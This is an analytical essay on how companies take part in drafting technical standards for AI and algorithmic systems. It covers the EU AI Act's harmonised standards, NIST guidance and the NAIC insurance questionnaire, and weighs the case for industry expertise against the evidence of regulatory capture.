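# Industry participation in writing technical standards for algorithmic systems

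## How technical standards for algorithmic systems are written

A technical standard is a document that turns a general aim into specific requirements, methods or tests. Lawmakers rely on standards when they regulate algorithmic systems, meaning software that scores, ranks, predicts or generates content in ways that affect people. A statute can require a system to be safe or fair, but engineers still need to know what to measure. Committees at private organisations called standards bodies write some of these documents. Public agencies write others as guidance or as questionnaires for inspectors, which serve the same purpose but have different legal force.

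Companies help write the standards they must later follow, both by sitting on committees and by commenting on drafts. Defenders say these companies have much of the necessary technical knowledge. Critics reply that the companies will shape the rules in their own favour. Some critics also argue that standards bodies should not decide questions of rights and acceptable harm at all, whoever their members are. All these positions depend on how standards are drafted and which questions the law leaves for standards to decide.

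### What a law leaves open

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce the systems' risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, as amended to July 2026). It does not specify who makes that judgment or what level of risk is acceptable. It also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before a system goes on the market, but does not set those metrics or thresholds.

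Before anyone can test for acceptable risk, someone has to choose a metric, the data, a threshold, a tester and a consequence. The choice of metric alone can change whether the risk looks tolerable. Suppose an employer wants software that shortlists applicants, and the risk is that it treats women worse than men. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and 300 in each group are qualified. The software shortlists 300 men, of whom 240 are qualified, and 250 women, of whom 180 are qualified. The selection rate for women is 83% of the rate for men (25% against 30%), which clears the four-fifths ratio that US employment agencies have used as a rule of thumb since 1978. But the software misses 40% of the qualified women (120 of 300), compared with 20% of the qualified men (60 of 300).

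The threshold matters just as much. If the required ratio is 90% instead of 80%, the software fails on selection rates too. Both results also depend on the data. Applicants to one employer may not resemble applicants to the next, and the label "qualified" may come from past hiring decisions that carry the bias the test is meant to detect. The vendor, an outside laboratory or a regulator can run the test, and they differ in what they can see and what they stand to lose. After a bad result, the vendor may have to withdraw the product, retrain it or only add a note to a file. A standard is rigorous to the degree that it fixes these five things so that a deficient system would fail.

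CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a European draft that went out for comment in May 2026, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Article 9 does not say who judges whether a risk is acceptable. Under the draft, the provider does, following a prescribed process of risk analysis, test plans, test reports and periodic review.

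A standard may omit a numerical threshold for a sound technical reason, so the omission does not prove that a company wanted it. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They argue that a standard for all kinds of AI systems can therefore specify methods and forms of evidence, while companion standards for each sector set the thresholds. They add that many AI systems give different outputs when run twice on identical inputs, so a test must also define how much variation it allows.

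### The European procedure

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 European countries, some outside the EU. Their standards come from many sources, but a *harmonised* standard is one they write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law.

The request names the legal provisions that need support and sets a deadline. For the AI Act, the European Commission lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It first asked for the standards in May 2023, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025. Companies have no formal role at this stage, but any interested party may propose new work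 to the standards bodies, as Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* explains. Before it issues a request, the Commission also consults Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, and recognised consumer, environmental and trade-union bodies.

Companies are most directly involved in a standard's wording during drafting. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, with the Danish standards body as its secretariat. Experts from companies, universities and civil society apply through their national standards body and then work in small groups on particular texts, where they can propose sentences and argue for them. The choice of a single word can change what a standard requires, since "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, as Bisconti and Galisai explain. Each group works by consensus. According to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal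 Vote*, the convenor judges whether the group has reached consensus, and the group must agree with that judgment. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but they do not draft.

CEN-CENELEC tasks JTC 21 with identifying and adopting suitable international standards, including those of the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main worldwide standards bodies. A company that helped draft an international standard may therefore see its work adopted in Europe.

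When JTC 21 considers a draft mature, it sends the text to the national members for a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment. In each country a *national mirror committee*, the national counterpart of JTC 21, discusses the comments. CEN-CENELEC asks each member to consult its mirror committees and "define one position", and the national body then casts a weighted vote. Companies can take part both as commenters and as members of the mirror committee that settles the country's position, but they do not vote at European level. The recognised interest groups do not vote either. *Standards in 60 seconds* (2016), a guide by ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, notes that ANEC has no vote but may present its views directly to the committees.

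If the enquiry brings unanimous approval, the standard goes straight to publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*. Otherwise, the drafters revise the text and submit it for a formal vote. National bodies can no longer change the contents during that vote, and adoption requires at least 71% of the weighted votes, according to Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*. All members must then give the standard national status and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

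In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened this sequence for AI. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) describes an exceptional and temporary measure under which a positive enquiry can replace the formal vote. The drafters then hold comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. This weakens the only open invitation for people outside the working group to change the text, because a good objection may have no effect until a later edition. Having an expert in the working group, who can influence the text before the enquiry, therefore becomes more important for companies and everyone else.

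A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains its special legal effect only when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first assesses the text against the AI Act and its own request for the standard, and it can refuse to publish the reference. The Act also lets it write substitute rules, known as common specifications. Member states and the European Parliament may still object after the reference appears, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it. Companies have no formal role in these steps.

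One AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management for AI providers, has completed the whole procedure. It is the first published standard in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision. The other requested standards were still in development that month.

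### The procedure at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, takes part in the work of standards bodies and also publishes its own AI guidance. NIST controls the drafting of that guidance from start to finish. Its best-known AI guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that Congress ordered in legislation enacted at the start of 2021.

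NIST began work on its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 with a request for information, a published list of open questions that anyone could answer. It followed with a concept paper in December 2021 and full drafts in March and August 2022. It also invited written comments and held public workshops before releasing version 1.0 in January 2023. Companies could take part at every step before the release. A request for information comes before any draft exists, so respondents can still propose the vocabulary and scope of the whole document, while comments on a second draft more often concern a single paragraph.

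NIST staff decide which suggestions to accept, without a vote. US agencies must respond to significant comments when they make binding rules but not when they issue voluntary guidance, so a commenter may never learn why NIST accepted or rejected a proposal. NIST posted the comments on the framework online, so outsiders can compare them with successive drafts.

### The procedure at the NAIC

In the United States, individual states regulate insurance, and their commissioners write shared model laws and tools through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's AI tool is a four-part questionnaire that a state examiner can send to an insurer. The parts cover how many AI systems the insurer uses and for what, how it governs them, how its high-risk systems work, and what data go into them.

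A working group of regulators writes the text and publishes it as an exposure draft, a version open to comment before adoption. Insurers, their trade associations, consumer advocates and individual state regulators send letters, which the working group discusses in open meetings. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) adds a trial and lists ten states that would use the tool, a questionnaire, on insurers until September 2026. The regulators would then revise it, put it out for comment again and consider it for adoption at their national meeting in November.

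Companies can therefore take part by letter, in the meetings and again in the second round of comments. Insurers in the trial can also influence the questions, because examiners learn from their answers which ones work. Even after the NAIC's adoption, an insurer that failed to change a question nationally can raise it again with its home regulator, because the plan lets each pilot state adapt the questions to its own needs.

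### Legal force

The three kinds of document differ sharply in what happens to a company that follows or ignores them.

| Document | Who adopts it | If a company follows it | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | National standards bodies adopt it; the Commission cites it | Authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers | The company must show by other means that it meets the law |
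| NIST guidance | NIST | No legal effect of its own, though another law may attach one | No penalty of its own |
| NAIC questionnaire | The commissioners jointly; each state decides on its use | The examiner has answers, but the insurer gains no presumption that it obeys the law | Refusal can breach the state's examination law |

The *presumption of conformity*, in the table's first row, shifts the burden of proof. A provider must otherwise explain why its own methods satisfy the AI Act, but under the presumption the authorities must disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's public guidance. The presumption can be rebutted, and it covers only what the standard covers. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to articles of the Act, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and invites litigation. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but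 a provider that departs from one takes on work and legal risk that its competitors avoid. The incentive to follow standards will grow once the Act's high-risk rules begin to apply, in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

NIST guidance gains legal force only through laws that refer to it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, offered a defence to companies that followed the NIST framework and corrected violations they found. The NAIC questionnaire sets no pass mark and instead relies on examiners' existing legal powers, which they are instructed to cite when they demand answers.

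### Two judgments on harmonised standards

A private body writes harmonised standards, but public authorities give them legal weight. The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on their legal status.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish contractor sued its supplier of crushed stone after pyrite in the stone swelled and damaged a building in Dublin. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a document that a private organisation had written. The Court said that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published the standard's reference. It relied on the Commission's control over the process, from the request through monitoring to publication. The Court also held that the presumption attached to a standard did not bind the Irish court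 in deciding whether the goods met the terms of a sales contract.

If the Commission's control justifies the standard's status, the extent of that control matters. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it "is not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked how that was consistent with *James Elliott*. The European Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text against the law, but maintained that it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the procedure was sound and the standard matches the legal requirements. That division works well enough for a standard on the strength of a bolt, but the technical content and the legal requirement are hard to tell apart when the standard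 concerns "acceptable" risk to fundamental rights.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission had refused because standards bodies hold copyright in the texts and sell them. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such a standard.

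The Commission reads this judgment narrowly. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference is published, so the duty of disclosure covers the finished standard but not drafts, minutes or the contributions of individual experts. It also says it must refuse to release preparatory papers if disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, unless an overriding public interest requires it.

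### Presence, access, influence and capture

Arguments about industry's role in these procedures often slide between four different claims, which need different evidence.

*Presence* means that a company takes part by having an employee in a working group or its name on a comment letter. A membership list can show this. *Access* means an opportunity to make a case to the people who write or decide on standards, whether in a drafting session, at a public meeting or in a letter that regulators read, so a company can have access without a seat in a working group. A company that has a seat may also stay silent.

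*Influence* is a change in the final text that would not have occurred without a company's participation. If a company asks that a test report cover only "significant" errors and the word appears in the next draft, this suggests influence, but a regulator may have made the same request, or the drafters may have already planned the edit. A match between the text and what a company wanted is even weaker evidence, because the two may coincide for unrelated reasons. A convincing case needs successive drafts, dated comments and, ideally, the drafters' own reasons. Influence can also remove text. If a working group drops a numerical threshold before the public enquiry, outsiders see only the draft without it. Influence is not always bad, since a company may point out that a proposed test does not work.

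Some procedures make it easier than others for an outsider to trace who wrote the text. The NAIC's working draft has margin notes in which staff name the person or association behind particular edits. Authorship is hardest to trace in JTC 21, whose text has the strongest legal effect. The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for, and its internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

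*Capture* means that rules persistently put the regulated industry's interest ahead of the public purpose they are meant to serve. To show it, a critic must find a pattern across many decisions and defend a view of what the public purpose required. A single weak clause is not enough to show capture, even if a company demonstrably wrote it.

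## The case for industry participation

In its 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission called industry's role in standardisation "central" because companies have the expertise to turn legal requirements into technical specifications and are the main users of the standards. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had already described industry's majority among the participants as "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

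Defenders of industry participation also argue that companies will ignore a voluntary standard they cannot accept, and that standards that match across countries lower costs. All of the defenders' arguments contain some truth, but they support different kinds of participation, and some fall well short of justifying the drafting role that companies have in Europe.

### What companies know

A company that sells hiring software knows what its training data contain, which errors its customers complain about and how much the software's output varies between runs. A regulator can ask for this information but may not know which questions to ask. People who draft a standard without it can easily write a test that a useless system would pass.

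The AI Act's accuracy requirement is an example. In *European AI Standards*, a study of how companies are preparing for the Act's standards, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) suggest that "performance" would be a better word, because accuracy is only one measure of performance. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of outputs that are correct. If 100 of the 10,000 claims an insurer screens are fraudulent, software that clears every claim is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. A requirement to choose and justify suitable measures of performance, such as the share of fraudulent claims missed, would expose the problem. Using "performance" would make the requirement clearer and, if anything, stricter.

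All three authors have ties to the AI industry, so this is the kind of correction that defenders of industry participation have in mind. But it appears in a footnote, not in a proposal to a drafting committee. The authors also credit it to the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, so useful technical knowledge exists outside companies too.

The European Commission has some of that knowledge. In February 2025 about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the draft AI standards, which company engineers and other experts had written. The officials found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements, and the Commission concluded that its staff had the expertise to carry out the final review. But judging a draft is easier than writing one, so officials might still have struggled to produce the standards without company engineers.

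### Advice, drafting and votes

Companies' expertise is a good reason to ask them for evidence and take their answers seriously, but a weaker reason to let them write the requirement. An engineer may know better than anyone how often a fraud detector flags honest customers, but that knowledge does not determine how many such errors are acceptable.

The case for letting companies help draft standards is mainly practical. The wording of a requirement depends on the test that will check it, and people who run such tests can see at once when the wording requires something they cannot measure. In a drafting session, they may fix in minutes a problem that would take months to settle through written comments. NIST and the NAIC also draw on companies' knowledge, but public officials there keep control of the text. Their approach requires staff who understand the comments well enough to reject the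 bad ones. An agency with such staff has no reason to hand over the drafting for the sake of expertise alone.

Expertise is an even weaker reason for companies to have a say in national votes through the mirror committees. A technically skilled member may be the first to spot a defect in a draft, but once the other members understand it, that person's preference for a cheap test over a thorough one deserves no extra weight.

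Corporate Europe Observatory wants standards bodies to adopt rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that such a rule would shut out companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise". This is a good objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to a duty to disclose who employs each expert, because disclosure would exclude nobody.

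### US policy on private standards

In the United States, the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies", private organisations that work by general agreement. An agency may use other standards if the private ones would be unlawful or impractical for its purpose, but its head must explain the decision to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office.

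OMB's *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Circular A-119, revised in 2016) sets out how agencies should apply the law. OMB expects the policy to save the government the cost of developing its own standards and to reduce the burden of complying with regulation. It also wants agencies to rely more on private expertise. Agencies still follow the policy. NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) is the latest in a series that began in 1997, and it records the cases in which agencies used government standards instead of voluntary consensus standards.

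Despite this duty, OMB says that agencies always have discretion to decline a standard as "impractical", which includes one that would be ineffective, fail to meet the agency's needs or impose more burdens than another. To qualify, a standards body must also have a process that is open to interested parties and offers appeals, with "no single interest dominating the decision-making". When agencies choose a standard, OMB asks them to consider whether fees or other barriers kept small firms and public interest groups out of the process.

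The US policy also separates technical means from public ends. Congress told agencies to use private standards to carry out "policy objectives or activities determined by the agencies", and OMB confirms that agencies keep the authority to decide what level of risk is acceptable. OMB adds that mainly empirical standards for measurement or testing usually need less scrutiny. So a formula for calculating selection rates would need less scrutiny than a rule that a ratio of 80% is good enough. Under the European draft on risk management, by contrast, the provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

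The policy has lasted three decades, which suggests that agencies find private standards usable but shows little about whether those standards are strict enough. The policy also has limited reach in the cases considered here, because public officials wrote both the NIST framework and the NAIC questionnaire, and the 1995 act does not bind state insurance regulators.

### Standards that companies can apply

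A requirement offers no protection if it can't be carried out, and the people who must carry it out often notice the problem first. The best evidence on how companies see the AI Act's standards comes from Kilian and colleagues' in-depth interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI. These ranged in size from five staff to about 4,000 and included the model developer Mistral, the defence company Helsing, and businesses in healthcare, finance, manufacturing and legal services.

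Many interviewees did not know what evidence would prove compliance, especially for bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its systems but was unsure which methods it could use to validate their performance. A legal technology start-up struggled to reconcile the Act's logging requirements with professional secrecy laws that differ between member states. Drafters need to hear about such problems, and fixing them need not make tests easier to pass.

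The interviewees also objected to the cost. Some expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. Legal technology companies estimated the cost at €200,000 to €300,000 a year, and a medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000.

These figures are rough. When the study appeared in March 2025, CEN and CENELEC had not yet published any standard written specifically to support the Act, so companies were estimating the cost of rules they had not seen in final form. They also had a reason to estimate high. Kilian and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 23 organisations, and they have interests in the subject themselves. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Jäck works at the policy institute of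 the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The study usefully records the difficulties companies report, but its figures cannot show what compliance costs the average provider.

A company may call a requirement unworkable because it is impossible, unclear or expensive. Removing a contradiction between two laws does the public no harm, but dropping a test because it is expensive saves the company money and leaves someone else with the risk. The timetable raised a similar conflict between companies and the public. Most interviewees thought it impractical to comply by August 2026, because a single standard typically takes about 12 months to implement, and the interview study recommended a delay of at least a year. EU legislators have since moved the first date for high-risk systems to December 2027. This gives companies more time to prepare, but job applicants must wait 16 months longer for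 the Act's protections against faulty hiring software.

Auditors and authorities also have to work with a standard. They need test results they can check, and a report format that suits a vendor's engineers may be of little use to them.

### Voluntary use

Defenders of industry participation argue that the people who write a voluntary standard need companies' agreement, because companies can ignore it. This argument is strongest for guidance such as the NIST framework, which companies can ignore without penalty, so NIST has good reason to ask them what they would use.

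The argument that companies are more likely to follow standards they helped to write is much weaker for harmonised standards, because the presumption of conformity gives companies a strong incentive to follow even a standard they dislike. Kilian and colleagues warn that market surveillance authorities may also treat a departure from the standards as a sign that a product breaks the law, and say this has already happened under other product safety rules. A provider facing these pressures will probably follow the standard whether or not companies helped to write it.

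Acceptance still matters for companies outside the high-risk rules, because they can ignore a standard that they find pointless or too expensive. Some interviewees in the defence sector, which the Act largely exempts, saw a competitive advantage in following the high-risk standards anyway. Other companies expected to comply voluntarily because their customers might fall under the Act.

A widely used standard is valuable only if it changes what companies do. If all 100 vendors in a market adopt a test that every existing product passes, the test will remove no deficient systems, whereas a stricter test that only 50 vendors adopt might remove several. A regulator that drops a demanding requirement to win over the remaining vendors therefore needs to consider what protection it is giving up.

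### Compatibility across markets

Companies that sell in several countries save money if one set of tests satisfies all their regulators. Kanevskaia (2025) argues in *European Harmonised Standards under the EU AI Act* that standards align practices across industries and make markets more predictable, which enables global trade. World Trade Organization rules also encourage shared standards. OMB explains that they require the United States to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective.

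The exception matters for AI because an international standard may have a different aim from the European law. About two thirds of JTC 21's projects build on international standards or are joint work with ISO and IEC, according to Kilian and colleagues. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules, partly because its approach to risk differs from the Act's. Using it would have saved companies some work but would not have met the Act's requirements.

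Similar arguments apply within the United States, where an insurer may face a different regulator in every state. In *Exposure Draft of AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2025), a letter to the NAIC about its draft questionnaire, the American Academy of Actuaries writes that a consistent approach helps to "minimize fragmentation and compliance burdens". The Academy also praises the freedom the draft leaves to individual states. These aims conflict to some extent, since every question a state changes brings back some of the work that a common questionnaire would save.

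Technical standards cannot remove every difference between markets. Healthcare companies told Kilian and colleagues that regulatory discrepancies already delayed their entry into the EU and made the United States a more attractive place to launch first. But many of their complaints concerned national laws or conflicting interpretations of EU rules, which only legislators, courts and authorities can resolve. Even where a common standard would help, companies need not write it. The best argument for including them is that a company selling in ten countries will often notice a conflict between two national tests before any of the regulators does.

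### Large and small firms

Companies often want different things from a standard, although these arguments treat industry as a single group with shared knowledge and needs. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small firms. An annual bill of €100,000 comes to €5,000 per employee in a company of 20 people, but only €25 in a company of 4,000. The larger company's bill would probably be higher, but it would have to be 200 times as high to impose the same burden per employee. A large company may therefore accept, or even welcome, a demanding standard that its smaller competitors cannot afford to meet.

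In interviews with Kilian and colleagues, established healthcare and legal technology providers said that regulation could increase trust in their products, while younger companies feared it would keep them out of the market. Financial technology companies worried that overly prescriptive requirements would favour established institutions.

Small firms also have less chance to press their views. Only a small fraction of the interviewed providers actively took part in AI standardisation, and most small and medium-sized ones participated "rarely" or "irregularly". They blamed a lack of money, staff and knowledge, and several thought the process favoured large corporations. If a standard has to work for the companies that apply it, a committee made up mostly of large companies will hear only part of the relevant evidence.

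Small firms have some representation. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards chairs the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The group's convenor can make sure it hears small firms' objections, but cannot supply detailed knowledge of every kind of product those firms make.

Companies' interests also conflict for reasons other than size. A business that builds a high-risk product on another company's general-purpose model must meet the high-risk requirements and may try to pass some of the work on to the model's developer. Each company then benefits if a standard expects more of the testing and documentation from the other. Testing companies benefit from detailed testing requirements, which bring them customers.

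Kilian and colleagues recommend public money to help start-ups and small firms join the committees, and they explicitly exclude large companies from the subsidy. The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law would instead strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can participate effectively (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to approve it.

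## The case that industry bends the rules in its favour

The companies whose expertise a drafting committee most needs often benefit most from a lenient test. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that industry's involvement in standard-setting could weaken the limits the AI Act places on AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. Warnings like this rest on a causal argument. Companies have large sums at stake in a few clauses, so they pay for more staff and gain more experience than anyone else. This gives them more committee seats and more control over the text, which they use to weaken the rules.

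### Stakes, staff and seats

Suppose a stricter bias test for hiring software would cost each of five vendors €2 million a year and be worth €20 a year to each of a million job applicants. The test is worth having, since it brings €20 million in benefits for €10 million in costs. But a vendor can profitably spend €200,000 on a full-time expert to argue against it, while no applicant would spend more than €20 to argue for it. Applicants could pool their money in a consumer organisation, but each gains from the test whether or not they contribute, so most will not.

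A company that can afford such an expert can also keep the same person on a committee for years. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, draws on social media profiles, public documents and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standardisation. An expert from a non-profit told the group that it took nine months just to get access to documents, while some other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. With so few writers, one full-time expert has a lot of influence. Companies and consultancies also supplied 55% of the JTC 21 participants that the group could identify.

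None of this guarantees weaker rules. Even when companies outnumber everyone else, they may block one another, because a vendor and its customers often want opposite things. National bodies can also vote a draft down, and the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard.

Companies that control the text of a standard can also make it too demanding for their competitors to meet. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, describe a 1986 design standard for skis, which Japan's Consumer Product Safety Association adopted at the request of the country's young ski industry, ostensibly because Japanese snow was different. The committee had shut foreign manufacturers out of its meetings, and none of their skis met the standard. It lasted until the US and European governments began a trade dispute, by which time the sales season was effectively over.

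### Five routes to control of the text

Corporate Europe Observatory describes several ways large technology companies can steer the AI Act's standards. The evidence varies a good deal, even for a single method.

A company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained this on the record, and published membership lists show Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM on both the French and the British AI committees. The evidence that colleagues in different delegations act together comes from testimony. Dornier recalled experts defending comments from colleagues in other delegations. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. If that account is accurate, a convenor looking for consensus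 could mistake one company's opinion for agreement among seven countries.

Consultants can hide whose interests they represent. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on JTC 21, and participants in its meetings give only their name and country. Unnamed sources said that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Corporate Europe Observatory identifies no client behind any particular consultant, so this remains an allegation, and the committee's secrecy makes it hard to confirm or disprove.

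Companies can also offer their own policies as a first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standardisation for a long time, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company with an internal policy, such as one on testing for bias, can submit it as the text that everyone else works from. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Shrishak spoke under his own name, but he described the practice in general terms and did not trace any clause to a company's policy.

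Chairing and editing roles are better documented. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Microsoft co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. A public overview of JTC 21's work named editors for seven related ISO and IEC standards, and six of the seven editors represented companies. Editors write up the group's decisions, which gives them real control over wording. Heads of delegation have less freedom, because the rules require them to present the position their national committee agreed. One anonymous expert thought their power lay in how they present it: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

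The last route is to settle matters in ISO and IEC before Europe takes them up. By their own figures from December 2023, CEN adopted 35% of its standards directly from ISO, and CENELEC took 81% from IEC. The consumer, trade-union, environmental and small-business groups that have a right to take part in CEN and CENELEC have no automatic place in the international bodies. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, said openly that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer "best practice" to enforceable requirements. The only person to blame lobbying for the weakness of the international texts was an anonymous expert, who said companies had kept them to recommendations because requirements cost money. This route can also fail, as it did when JTC 21's experts found ISO/IEC 42001 a poor fit for the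 Act's quality management rules and agreed to depart from it where necessary.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of its interviewees came from organisations that oppose the companies in these committees. They may be right about what they saw, but they are not neutral witnesses. In the same investigation, civil society participants said they were making a positive difference in the working groups, which would be impossible if companies fully controlled the text. The investigation makes a good case that large companies hold many positions from which they could shape the standards, but it offers much less evidence that they changed particular clauses.

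### Comments on US federal rules

Better evidence of influence comes from US federal agencies, which usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then publish a final version. Researchers can compare the two versions with what commenters asked for. In *Representative Rulemaking*, Rossi and Stack (2023) call it well established that regulated parties often dominate the substantive comments on proposed rules.

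*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) is the best-known study of whether such comments influence the final rules. Yackee and Yackee analysed more than 30 rules that drew little public attention and almost 1,700 comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew as the business share of the comments rose. This supports the inference that taking part gives industry control over the text, at least for obscure rules, and technical standards are usually obscure.

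A similar difference appears at a later stage, when the White House's budget office, OMB, reviews rules before agencies publish them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied OMB, but not when only public interest groups had. Yackee's 2019 review of research on rulemaking reports that the text of contentious rules changed by 18% on average during OMB's final review between 2005 and 2011. That figure doesn't show how much the rules' requirements changed, because a one-word edit can remove a requirement and a long edit may leave them all intact.

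The legal scholar Richard Pierce concludes from such findings, in an essay for The Regulatory Review, that the comment process "invariably" biases decisions towards regulated firms. Other research suggests that the bias depends on circumstances. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups and found that congressional attention limited the groups' influence, while presidential attention did not. In particular, agencies conceded less to interest groups when Congress had written a clear statute. If the same holds for standards committees, companies should have the most influence where a law is vaguest, as with the AI Act's "acceptable" risk.

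Other groups sometimes influence rules too. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar finds that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A small firm and a consumer group with the same objection may therefore do better together than alone.

The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) challenges this case more broadly. It reports that when policy historians credit interest groups with a significant change in US policy, they often name advocacy groups, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. This conflicts with the work on comments less than it seems to, because historians tend to study major public decisions, where advocacy groups can rally support, and their accounts may leave out a company that quietly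 prevented a change. A dispute over how to calculate an error rate is more like the obscure rules in Yackee and Yackee's sample than like those major decisions.

### Contacts before the first draft

By the time an agency asks for comments, it has already made many of its choices. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, tried to measure what happens earlier. They studied 90 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from sources such as coke ovens and boat factories. EPA did not have to record contacts that took place before it published a proposal, but it recorded many of them. Law students counted these contacts and classified the changes EPA made in response to comments.

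The imbalance before the proposal was far greater than in the comments:

| Average per rule | Industry | State regulators | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | not given here | 2.4 |

Industry had another 86 written exchanges per rule that began with EPA's requests for information. In much of the early contact, therefore, companies were supplying facts that EPA had asked for, as defenders of industry participation would expect. But the same contacts gave companies a chance to shape the proposal. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months turning the company's internal practices into a 300-page draft regulation before EPA had begun its own process. The official said it had "a tremendous impact". This account matches the practice that Shrishak describes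 in Europe.

Industry sent 81% of the formal comments, and public interest groups sent none on more than half of the rules. The EPA made about 13 significant changes per rule in response to comments, and 83% of them weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule, but more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

These figures are less reliable than they look. EPA's explanations rarely named the commenter, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that every weakening change came from industry. The students often disagreed about how to classify changes, especially the few that favoured public interest groups. The method also counted all changes equally, whether they gave plants a little more flexibility in meeting a limit or exempted a whole class of plants. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes, but so did rules with more comments from public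 interest groups. Contested rules probably attract more comments from both groups, which makes the link between industry comments and weaker rules harder to interpret.

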